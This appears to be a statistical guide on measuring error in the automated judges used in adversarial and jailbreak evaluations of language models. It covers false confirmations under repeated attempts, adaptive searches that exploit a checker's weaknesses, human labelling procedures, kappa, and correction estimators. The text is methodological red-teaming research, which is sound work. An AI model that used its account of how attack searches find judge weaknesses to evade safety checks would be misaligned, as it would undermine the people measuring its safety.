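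The difference between 28 and 49 percent is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 28 and 35 percent could be. The rates don't apply to adversarial evaluations. The checker only compared final answers, so many of the rejected answers probably had the right number but faulty reasoning. Two language models also found more false acceptances in the latest group (13 to 24 percent) than in the earliest (7 to 12 percent), but their rates were much lower.

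Real attempts aren't independent. If a reference answer is wrong, the judge may well confirm a false failure on every attempt at that question and on none at others, so making 15 attempts would add very little to the share of questions with a false failure. If each attempt has a fixed 1 percent chance of a false confirmation, the chance of at least one in 15 attempts can't exceed 15 percent, however the attempts depend on each other. The 14 percent calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

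But the chance of a false confirmation may not stay fixed. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, point out that a search that learns from a checker's verdicts can find the checker's weaknesses. If feedback raised the chance from 1 to 3 percent per attempt, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one false confirmation on 37 percent of questions.

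A proposed stopping rule limits the risk of accepting a false success over repeated attempts. It needs a log of earlier searches in which the true outcome of every attempt is known. For each new attempt, the rule computes a number that is large when the judge's recent scores resemble those of real successes, and that averages at most 1 when the success is false. A false success therefore has at most a 1-in-150 chance of reaching 150. If the search accepts only successes that reach 150, its chance of a false acceptance in 15 attempts is at most 15/150, or 10 percent. This holds even if the attacker adapts to the judge, provided the new search comes from the same process as the logged ones.

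The guarantee requires a large log of false cases. The number can't exceed one plus the count of logged false cases at the same attempt, so reaching a threshold of 150 requires at least 149 of them for each of the 15 attempts. Hegazy and colleagues use the log to relax the thresholds where possible. They tested the method on simulated data and protein design, not on altered questions.

### Human labels on 6,642 reported successes

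*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how much judge errors inflate success rates in safety tests, where an attack succeeds if the target model gives a harmful response. These tests have no reference answers, so the judge decides what counts as harmful. The researchers tested four target models with 100 harmful requests, presented in five ways, including unaltered. An automatic judge scored the responses, and people then rated only those it had counted as successes, from 1 to 5. Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

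The published counts are inconsistent in two places. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid annotators labelled 4,272, which adds up to the 6,642 given in the abstract. One passage gives 6,442 instead, probably a misprint. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78 percent and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent. These counts add up to 6,642, but 1,437 is 22 percent of that total, so either the percentages or the labels are swapped. The percentages are more likely to be wrong, because the paper also notes that responses became rarer as the ratings rose from harmless to harmful.

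On that reading, only 22 percent of the labelled successes were real, although the paper describes the two groups as relatively balanced. This figure depends on the mix of models and methods in the sample, so it isn't the judge's precision in general.

The researchers multiply each success rate by the judge's precision to correct for false confirmations. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. That method also made the most attempts, up to 10,000 per request, which gave the judge far more chances to confirm a failure falsely. The correction can't account for failures the judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it rejected.

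The title refers to a test of four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful. Their accuracy was often close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But one judge had already flagged every response in the sample, which removed easy cases such as plain refusals. The result is therefore much more relevant to a second stage, which also receives only flagged cases, than to ordinary responses, on which these judges may do better than chance.

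The judges also shared many of their errors. One judge was right on 54 percent of all cases, but on only 17 percent of the cases that all the others got wrong. Most of these are hard for every judge, like the hard cases in the earlier example, so a second judge removes few of the false confirmations.

The researchers recommend collecting several responses that the judge counts as successes for each request, instead of stopping at the first. If each had an independent 22 percent chance of actually being harmful, at least one of five would be harmful 71 percent of the time. But if the target model never gives a harmful response to a particular request, even a hundred judged successes will all be false positives. Collecting more helps mainly by giving people more cases to check.

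### Errors that come and go

Repeated attempts also pick up the target model's own random errors, which a perfect judge would confirm. The same formula applies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a success that has a 1 percent chance on each attempt has a 98 percent chance of occurring at least once in 392 attempts, even if the alteration has no effect.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 and checked the responses in three ways. With one response per request, none of the checks found any successes. With 100 responses per request, a search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a language-model judge counted 25, and the researchers' informal reading counted about 21. They recommend testing unaltered requests with as many attempts as the attack receives, to separate the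 effect of altering the requests from the effect of extra attempts.

Hou and colleagues ran this kind of control for MASTER, their automated rewriter. They sampled answers to the original questions as many times as MASTER had tried rewritten ones, and counted a question as failed if any answer was wrong. The table gives the failure rates in percent.

| Target model and test | Original question, repeated | Rewritten by MASTER |
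|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8B), GSM8K | 39 | 62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 68 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8B), MATH-500 | 42 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 78 | 89 |

Rewriting produced more failures than repetition alone in every case, so the alterations seem to have an effect. But repetition alone produced between 64 and 88 percent as many. Even a model with a low error rate can fail on many questions when it attempts each one repeatedly. If the distilled model made an error on 3.3 percent of its attempts at every question, it would fail at least once on about 39 percent of questions within 15 attempts.

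The two columns aren't fully comparable. Hou and colleagues ran the repeated questions at temperature 0.6, which makes the model's choice of words partly random. The rewritten column shows their main results, which they obtained at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Repeating the original questions at temperature 0 would have produced very few failures, since the model had already answered them correctly. But even at temperature 0, a harmless rewording can make the model generate a different response, much as a new random sample would. The difference of 22 points for the distilled model on GSM8K is therefore only a rough estimate of what the rewriting contributed.

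Hou and colleagues gave the target models each successful rewriting five more times, at temperature 0.6. On average, the models answered correctly 47 and 54 percent of the time on GSM8K, and 41 and 46 percent on MATH-500. The researchers conclude that the weaknesses are reproducible. The new runs are good evidence of how often these rewritings cause errors, because nobody selected the runs for their outcome. But an average near 50 percent could mean that every rewriting fails half the time, or that half of them always fail and the rest never do. Hou and colleagues also didn't retest the questions in their original wording, and these questions may already have been harder than average.

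The retest shows that the headline rate is higher than the error rate on a single attempt. MASTER found a successful rewriting for 62 percent of the distilled model's GSM8K questions, but these rewritings caused an error on only 46 percent of new attempts. Sending each rewriting once would therefore produce errors on about 28 percent of the questions. For Llama 3.2 1B, the same calculation reduces the rate from 94 percent to about 50 percent.

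Whether an intermittent error should count as real depends on the evaluation's purpose. If many people will ask the same question, or a single error could do serious harm, a model that is wrong one time in twenty has a problem, and an evaluator may reasonably search for any wrong answer. But with enough attempts, almost every question will then count as a failure, and the result will depend more on the number of attempts than on the alterations.

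One wrong answer isn't enough to show that an alteration causes errors. The evaluator needs to run both the original and altered questions repeatedly, as in CatAttack's later experiment. Even five new runs of the altered question can filter out most random errors. Suppose the evaluator keeps an altered question only if at least two of the five answers are wrong. A question with a 3 percent error rate would be kept less than 1 percent of the time, and one with a 46 percent error rate would be kept 76 percent of the time. Because this rule discards about a quarter of the questions that fail nearly half the time, the evaluator should publish the number of wrong answers for each question as well as the number of questions kept.

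## Checking the judge against human labels

The worked examples so far have mostly assumed the judge's error rates. An evaluator can estimate these rates for a real judge by having people label a *calibration sample*, which is a set of cases the judge has already assessed, and comparing their labels with its verdicts.

### A labelling procedure

1. Write down what makes an altered input valid and what makes an answer wrong, with a few borderline examples of each.
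2. Draw random cases from three groups: failures the judge confirmed, cases it rejected, and answers the first stage passed. Take at most one attempt per question, because attempts on the same question often share the same fault.
3. Mix the groups, and remove the judge's verdicts and the names of the target models.
4. Give the altered problem alone to at least two annotators, and have each of them solve it.
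5. Show them the reference answer and the original question. They record whether the input is valid.
6. Show them the target model's answer. They record whether it is wrong.
7. Have another annotator settle any disagreements, but keep the first labels.
8. Count a case as a real failure only if the input is valid and the answer is wrong, then compare the result with the judge's verdict.

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) offers useful definitions for the first step. People checked 4,000 mathematical questions and 2,000 answers written by language models. The paper counts a question as faulty if its wording allows several readings, a necessary condition is missing, its conditions contradict each other, or the result is impossible in reality, like 2.5 students. An adversarial evaluation also has to check the reference answer. It has to narrow the definition of ambiguous wording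 too, because the paper includes excessive irrelevant information in it, which would make many distractors invalid by definition.

Their annotators, 30 graduate students in science and engineering, solved each question before judging it, so they had an independent answer to compare with both the reference and the target model's answer. The work took two months and cost about $50,000, or roughly $8 per item, so many evaluators can afford to label a sample of a few hundred cases.

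The judge's verdict has to stay hidden from human annotators because people tend to adopt suggestions they see. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. Paid annotators assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, and a theme counted if at least three of five annotators chose it. Their labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent when they worked alone, and by 81 to 87 percent when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's measured performance rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its labels were the same. Seeing the suggestions didn't make the annotators faster.

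Themes are more subjective than mathematical answers, so the effect is probably smaller for annotators who have already solved the problem. It may still be large for those who couldn't solve it.

The judge's verdict can also influence the labels later, when people settle disputes. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests whether language models invent software that doesn't exist, labelled 138 responses by hand, blind to the judge's output, then re-examined every case where the judge disagreed. The final labels matched the judge's in 94 percent of cases. The second look may well have corrected some human mistakes, but it could only raise the agreement, and any mistake that the human and the judge shared stayed in the data.

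*CheckerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write programs to find flaws in code, avoids this problem. Three annotators labelled every item independently, without access to the judge's labels or reasons, and the majority label became the reference.

### What each group estimates

The earlier example of 1,000 altered problems, 60 of them real failures, shows why the sample needs all three groups.

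| Group | Cases | Real failures | What a random sample estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the judge | 74 | 55 | Precision (74%) |
| Rejected by the judge | 78 | 3 | Failures the judge missed (4% of the group) |
| Passed by the first stage | 848 | 2 | Failures the first stage missed (0.2% of the group) |

An evaluator who labels only confirmed cases can estimate precision but not sensitivity, because the labels would be the same whether the other two groups contained five real failures or 50. The *Coin Flip* audit therefore couldn't measure missed failures.

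A judge's precision and sensitivity can be very different. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether proposed merges of two programmers' conflicting edits were acceptable. People had already labelled all 292 cases. Every proposal the judge accepted was acceptable, but it accepted only 64.6 percent of the acceptable ones. These figures imply that it accepted 117 good proposals and wrongly rejected 64 others. Checking only the accepted proposals would have missed those 64 errors.

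Failures that the first stage missed are hard to find because it passed so many answers. A random sample of 100 of the 848 passed answers has a 78 percent chance of containing neither of the two real failures. An evaluator who finds no failures in the sample can be fairly confident only that the true share is below about 3 percent, which would still allow 25 missed failures.

These labels take little work. When an answer matches its reference, either the reference is correct and so is the answer, or the reference is wrong and the question is an invalid input. This group can therefore contain a real failure only if the first stage treated two different answers as equal. Annotators can compare each answer with its reference first, and solve the problem only if the two differ.

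An evaluator who combines several groups of labelled cases into one agreement rate has to weight each group by its share of all responses. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, compared two judges on 3,000 responses and found 252 disagreements. One of the researchers labelled all of these and another 252 cases on which the judges agreed. After weighting, the main judge, a DeepSeek model, matched the human labels in 91.4 percent of cases. Without weighting, the figure would have been about 77 percent, because disagreements made up half of the labelled cases but only 8 percent of all responses.

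### MASTER's human check

Hou and colleagues used human labels to choose MASTER's verifier. Three graduate-level annotators received the original question, the altered question, the reference answer and the target model's response. Like the verifier, they checked whether the altered question kept its original meaning and whether the response was wrong. A majority vote decided each case.

The annotators upheld 98.00 percent of the failures confirmed by Qwen2.5-32B and 90.67 percent of those confirmed by GPT-4o mini. These percentages are consistent with samples of 150 cases per judge, with 147 and 136 upheld. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't establish that Qwen was the better judge overall. A judge can achieve high precision by confirming only the most obvious failures, and the annotators didn't label any cases that either judge had rejected.

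Hou and colleagues chose Qwen and then checked another 120 of its confirmed failures, 60 from GSM8K and 60 from MATH-500. The annotators upheld 59 and 58 of them, or 117 in total (97.5 percent). The simplest formula for a 95 percent interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the upper limit above 100 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.975, n = 120 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 93 to 99 percent.

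The interval accounts for sampling error but not for annotators' mistakes. The judge had confirmed all 120 cases as failures, so an annotator who approved every case without reading it would have been right nearly every time. If the annotators missed half of the cases the judge had wrongly confirmed, there were six rather than three, and the precision was 95 percent. Including cases the judge had rejected would have revealed such carelessness.

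Hou and colleagues argue that they could favour precision over sensitivity, because any failures the verifier missed would mean that the target models are even less robust than reported. This is mostly right for a single model. MASTER reported failures on 185 of 300 GSM8K questions (61.67 percent) for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If the precision was at the bottom of the interval, about 13 of these were false, which still leaves a failure rate of at least 57 percent, however many failures the verifier missed.

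The claim that 61.67 percent is itself too low is stronger. It requires that the verifier missed real failures on at least as many of the other 115 questions as it falsely confirmed, or between about two and 13. That is quite plausible with up to 15 attempts per question, but Hou and colleagues measured the verifier's sensitivity only on unaltered questions.

The argument doesn't work for comparisons. MASTER reported failures on 192 questions for Llama-3-8B, only seven more than for the distilled model. If the verifier missed eight more of the distilled model's failures than of Llama's, the distilled model would actually have failed more often. Hou and colleagues also report that one kind of additional training reduced Llama's failures from 192 to 179. But training can change how a model writes its answers, and the count could also drop because the verifier misses more failures in the new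 style.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many evaluations report how often the judge agrees with people. This figure is easy to misread, because two labellers who both call most cases real will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors in models that describe satellite images, gives the standard formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

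Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both labellers labelled at random while each kept its own proportions of "real" and "not real". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose 180 of 200 flagged cases are real failures and the judge confirms all 200. The observed agreement is 180/200 = 0.9. The judge labels every case "real" and the humans label 90 percent of them "real", so the expected agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0. The evaluator would have had the same list of failures without the judge.

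Kappa would also be zero for both of MASTER's candidate judges, because the annotators labelled only cases that the judge had confirmed. Kappa is informative only if the sample also includes cases that the judge rejected.

In *MathDebugger*, 637 of the 800 answers to the simpler questions are right, so a judge that approved every answer would be correct 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o, now an old model, was correct 81 percent of the time. The published scores imply that it caught only about 80 of the 163 wrong answers and had a kappa of about 0.39.

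However, kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of real failures even if the judge stays the same. The table shows a judge with 95 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity on three sets of 200 flagged cases.

| Real failures | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 81.5% | 0.42 |

Two evaluators could therefore report very different kappas for equally good judges. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a judge by the average of its sensitivity and specificity. This average is 87.5 percent in all three rows, and 50 percent for a judge that confirms everything.

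In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3 percent of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge found 76 percent of the violations (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 85 percent of the other responses (its specificity). Another had a sensitivity of 57 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. The second judge was right more often overall, but Collot and colleagues consider the first better because it had the higher balanced accuracy. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare how often different models break the rule. An evaluator who wants to publish a list of individual failures might prefer the second judge, because 41 percent of the violations it confirmed were real, compared with 32 percent for the first. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately lets readers decide which matters more.

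### Why validity may be the harder judgement

Sharma and colleagues, whose attacks reword questions about a supplied text, had two annotators label 150 examples using the judge's instructions. The annotators decided whether each rewording kept the question's meaning and whether the target model's answer was a hallucination, meaning the text didn't support it. The table gives the kappas.

| Pair of labellers | Equivalent meaning | Hallucination |
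|---|---|---|
| Judge and first annotator | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Judge and second annotator | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| First and second annotator | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The annotators also agreed with each other less about meaning than about hallucination, so the judge's lower figures for meaning are not good evidence that it is weak. Disagreement among the annotators limits how precisely anyone can measure the judge's errors.

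Validity should be harder to judge than correctness, because an annotator has to rule out a second reading, a missing condition and a hidden contradiction before approving an altered problem. One correct solution is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

The difference is smaller in mathematics. In *MathDebugger*, annotators agreed almost equally on questions and answers for simple problems, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.87. On challenging problems, agreement fell to 0.72 for questions and 0.76 for answers, so difficulty mattered more than the kind of judgement. Among faults in questions, agreement was lowest for contradictions in challenging problems, at 0.69. One geometry problem gives an angle as either 30° or 45°, but the other conditions already determine it, and noticing this requires solving the whole problem.

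The order can also reverse. If the alteration adds a remark about cats to an olympiad problem, anyone can see that the remark is irrelevant, but few people can tell whether the answer is right.

A judge can be reliable on one criterion and unreliable on another. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of whether language models refuse to help people evade unjust rules, two reviewers checked a judge's labels on 200 responses. The kappas were 0.89 and 0.93 for whether the response helped, deflected or refused, but only 0.50 to 0.59 for engagement and harm, both of which the judge reported too often. A single combined label would have hidden this difference. With separate labels for validity and correctness, the evaluator knows which of the judge's instructions to revise.

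### Errors in the human labels

Human labels are sometimes wrong too, especially on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in step-by-step solutions. On competition and olympiad problems, the annotators hesitated when unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and more joined if they disagreed. For flawed solutions that remained in the dataset, the first three agreed 67 percent of the time on GSM8K's school problems but only 48 percent on Omni-MATH.

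Annotators should agree more often when they judge a final answer, as in an adversarial evaluation, than when they locate the first error, which is harder. But agreement will probably still fall as problems become harder. Reference solutions help only if they are correct, which an annotator has to check after an alteration. It is safer to show them after the annotator has attempted the problem.

Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30 percent of the solutions because no three of up to five annotators gave the same label. They also dropped the few solutions that annotators approved even though the final answer contradicted the reference. Both choices make sense for a benchmark that needs clean labels. In a calibration sample, however, dropping disputed cases would overstate the judge's accuracy, because the judge probably makes more errors on those cases. Dropping approved solutions that contradict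 the reference may also hide errors in the reference itself. An evaluator can keep the disputed cases and report a range. If annotators consider 170 of 200 confirmed failures real and 20 false, and can't settle the other 10, the judge's precision is between 85 and 90 percent.

Adding annotators reduces random mistakes. If each annotator is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 0.7 percent of the time. If each is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. On a problem with a misleading sentence, the errors probably aren't independent, so the majority will be wrong more often than this.

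Mistakes in the labels can make a judge look either worse or better than it is. A perfect judge would appear to have a precision of 95 percent if a single annotator wrongly rejected 5 percent of the real failures. But if the annotator and the judge are misled in the same way, the judge's wrong verdict is counted as correct.

With only one human label per case, it can be impossible to tell whether the judge or the human was wrong. Han and Kim (2026) discuss this problem in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study of 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each with one user's vote for the better one. Three judges from different companies all chose a winner in 2,351 pairs, and all three disagreed with the user in 15.8 percent of these. If their disagreements had been independent, all three would have disagreed with the user in only 3.5 percent.

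When all the judges disagree with a user's vote, they may share a bias, or the user may have chosen the response that most people would consider worse. Han and Kim couldn't separate the two explanations using single votes. When they combined the votes for each pair of chatbots, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among 23 comparisons, which suggests that noisy votes caused much of the disagreement. Preference votes are noisier than solutions to mathematical problems, but the remedy for both is to collect several independent labels on each case, which would show whether people consistently disagree with the judge or only one person did.

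### When a check no longer applies

Precision depends on how often the target model fails and how many attempts the attacker makes, so an evaluator can't carry it over to another evaluation. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the kinds of cases in the sample, though not directly on the share of real failures. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly confirmed 60 percent of hard cases and 10 percent of easy ones. Its specificity was 80 percent when a fifth of the cases were hard. If half of them were hard, the same judge's specificity would be 65 percent.

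A new target model may also write its answers in a different style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that decide whether a response is harmful. On the same dataset, small changes, such as a different response style, raised a judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful responses it missed) by up to 24 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, separately on responses from two target models, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite itself. For hallucination, the judge's kappas with the two annotators were 0.83 and 0.89 on its own responses, and both were 0.81 on GPT-5 nano's. They conclude that the judge doesn't favour itself, but kappa doesn't distinguish leniency from strictness, and favouritism would appear as missed hallucinations. By the second annotator's labels, the judge missed about 10 percent of the hallucinations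 in Gemini's responses and none in GPT-5 nano's. The subsets are too small for this difference to mean much, but sensitivity, the share of hallucinations the judge catches, is the better measure to compare.

The judge's task depends on the type of alteration. SECA's checker passed every rewording that annotators considered equivalent, but an evaluator can't tell from this whether the checker could verify a new reference answer after a number had changed.

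Hou and colleagues also ran MASTER on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, with GPT-5 as the verifier, and reported failure rates from 23 to 60 percent. The precision of 97.5 percent came from a different judge on easier problems, so it can't be applied to these rates.

An evaluator who adds a target model, a type of alteration or a harder set of problems needs new labels for it. A small sample can reveal a large drop in precision but not a small one. For example, MASTER's annotators found that 58 of 60 failures on MATH-500 were real, which is compatible with a precision from 89 to 99 percent.

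## Correcting the failure rate with a labelled sample

Once people have labelled a calibration sample, the evaluator can use it both to assess the judge and to correct the reported failure rate. The correction can estimate how many confirmed failures are false, though not which ones, and how many real failures the judge rejected.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the true share of real failures among the cases that the judge examines, and p the share that it confirms. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the judge confirms a share Se of the real failures and a share 1 − Sp of the other cases, so

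p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The numerator subtracts the share of cases the judge would confirm even if none were real failures. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the judge's chance of confirming a real failure minus its chance of confirming a case that is not a real failure.

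In the earlier example of 1,000 altered problems, the first stage flagged 152 cases and the judge confirmed about 74 of them, so p is 0.487. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80,

θ = (0.487 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.287 / 0.75 = 0.38.

That is 58 of the 152 cases, which matches the number of real failures that the first stage flagged.

The target model really failed on 60 problems, but the first stage passed two of those failures. The judge never saw them, so correcting its verdicts cannot recover them. To estimate how many failures the first stage missed, the evaluator has to label a random sample of the 848 passed answers and scale up the result. If one of 300 sampled answers is a real failure, the estimate for all 848 is 848/300, or about three, and the total rises from 58 to 61.

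*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, also corrects only the part of the failure rate that depends on a judge. A mechanical check first identifies some violations, and the judge assesses the remaining runs, so the paper measures the judge's error rates on those runs.

### How many labels the correction needs

The estimator assumes that the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, but a calibration sample only estimates them. If the true specificity in the example were 0.75 instead of 0.80, the corrected number of failures would be 51, and at 0.85 it would be 64.

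Errors in the corrected failure rate grow as J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) approaches 0, because the correction formula divides by J. A one-point error in p, the share of cases the judge confirms, changes the corrected rate by 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. When J is 0, the judge confirms real failures and other cases equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the failure rate and the formula divides by zero.

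With few labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels for estimating a judge's specificity on one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23. With p = 0, the correction's numerator can't be positive, so no choice of error rates would have recovered those defects.

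Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels. They count right answers rather than failures as positive, but the formulas work either way. If the judge examines n cases and the calibration sample contains m₁ real failures and m₀ other cases, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

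[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty in p, in the specificity and in the sensitivity. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each estimated error rate, make a similar adjustment to p, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. Applied to the 152 flagged cases, their method gives these 95 percent intervals:

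| Labelled cases | Interval for the share of real failures |
|---|---|
| 20 real failures, 20 others | 15% to 56% |
| 100 real failures, 100 others | 25% to 50% |
| Unlimited | 28% to 49% |

Even with unlimited labels, the interval would be 21 points wide, because 152 cases are a small sample of the failures that such an attack could produce. An evaluator with only 152 flagged cases should label them all, which takes less work than labelling 200 cases to calibrate the judge. The correction becomes useful when there are thousands of flagged cases.

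An equal split between real failures and other cases is seldom the best one. Lee and colleagues show that when the judge is fairly accurate, the interval is shortest if

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)) × m₁.

The procedure labels about ten cases of each kind, uses them to estimate the error rates, and allocates the remaining labels using this rule. In the example, the square root is 2 and the first factor is about 1.05, so 136 of 200 labels should go to other cases and 64 to real failures. With very many flagged cases, this would narrow the interval from about ±6.8 to ±6.2 points.

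Nobody knows which cases are real failures until they are labelled, so the evaluator could choose cases for labelling by the judge's verdict and weight the two verdict groups by size.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. The example is favorable because the corrected score is exactly zero (the judge has error rates of 30 and 10 percent and a raw score of 0.3), so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At a raw score of 0.5, the same labels give a width of about 0.2.

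The judge may not be worth using, since the evaluator could instead label the same number of randomly chosen cases and report the share that are real failures. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a lower variance than this direct estimate only when both exceed about 85 percent and the failure rate is not too far from one half. None of seven judges met this condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot responses. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

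### Starting from the human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* works in the opposite direction. It starts from the share of real failures among the labelled cases and uses the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled ones to improve that estimate. In its refined version, PPI++, the formula is

θ = Y + λ × (p − p′),

where Y is the share of real failures in a random labelled sample, p′ is the share of that sample that the judge confirmed, and p is the share it confirmed among the unlabelled cases. The weight λ determines how much the verdicts count.

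Suppose the first stage flags 15,200 cases and people label 200 of them, finding 80 real failures (40 percent). The judge confirms 51 percent of the labelled cases and 48.7 percent of the others. The sample seems to contain slightly too many failures by chance, so the estimate should be below 40 percent. With λ = 0.7, it becomes 0.40 + 0.7 × (0.487 − 0.51), or 38.4 percent.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best value of λ. When unlabelled cases far outnumber labelled ones, this value is close to the judge's precision minus the share of real failures among the cases it rejected, here 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. For a useless judge the difference is zero, so the formula uses only the human labels instead of dividing by a number near zero.

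A formula in Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, converts the gain into extra labels. If m of N cases have labels and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the labels are worth as much as

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

labels without a judge. For the judge in the example, ρ² is about 0.53, so the 200 labels do the work of about 420. The table compares the approximate 95 percent margins of error for the three methods, all with the same 200 random labels.

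| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is only slightly better than the labels alone because it uses them just to measure the judge's errors. The labels also show that 40 percent of a random sample were real failures, but the estimator does not use this direct evidence about the failure rate.

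Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 cases, of which people had labelled 20, 100 or 200. They varied the true rate from 10 to 90 percent and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60 to 80 percent, and ran each combination 1,000 times. The corrected estimates were less biased than the raw ones. PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than those of the original version, which fixes λ at 1. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60 percent, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

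Another test used three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and another model. It treated a random tenth of the votes as labelled and repeated the split 1,000 times with two judges. The 90 percent intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. In some cases, none of the intervals calculated from the raw verdicts contained the true rate.

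However, the usual formula would give an interval about 0.25 wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the judges, which were also weak (J between 0.14 and 0.46), seem to have added nothing. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not if it is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and never fewer than 15.

The disadvantage of PPI++ is that its labels must be a random sample of the cases in the evaluation, whereas Rogan–Gladen needs only error rates that still apply. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with a true rate of 50 percent and calibration sets with rates from 25 to 75 percent. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference and two other methods became biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the same pattern for its own method, which calibrates a judge's continuous scores. That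 method's estimates were off by 0.14 when the calibration set was unbalanced, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. However, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were much wider when the calibration and test sets matched.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method for small samples that accepts some bias to reduce the variance. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges computed from the labels. The average squared error fell by up to 9 percent, or up to 30 percent when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

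### One calibration sample for several target models

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator who tests several target models may want to calibrate the judge on one of them and apply its error rates to the rest. This is valid if, as Lee and colleagues assume, the judge's verdict depends only on whether the case is a real failure. But one model's answers may be harder to judge correctly than another's.

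Suppose that, for each of two target models, 38 percent of the flagged cases are real failures. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both models, but its specificity is 0.80 for model A and 0.70 for model B, which writes its answers in an unusual form. The judge confirms 48.5 percent of A's cases and 54.7 percent of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 38 percent for A and 46 percent for B, so the correction increases a false difference from 6 points to 8.

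The reason is that the specificity cancels when one corrected share is subtracted from the other:

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J.

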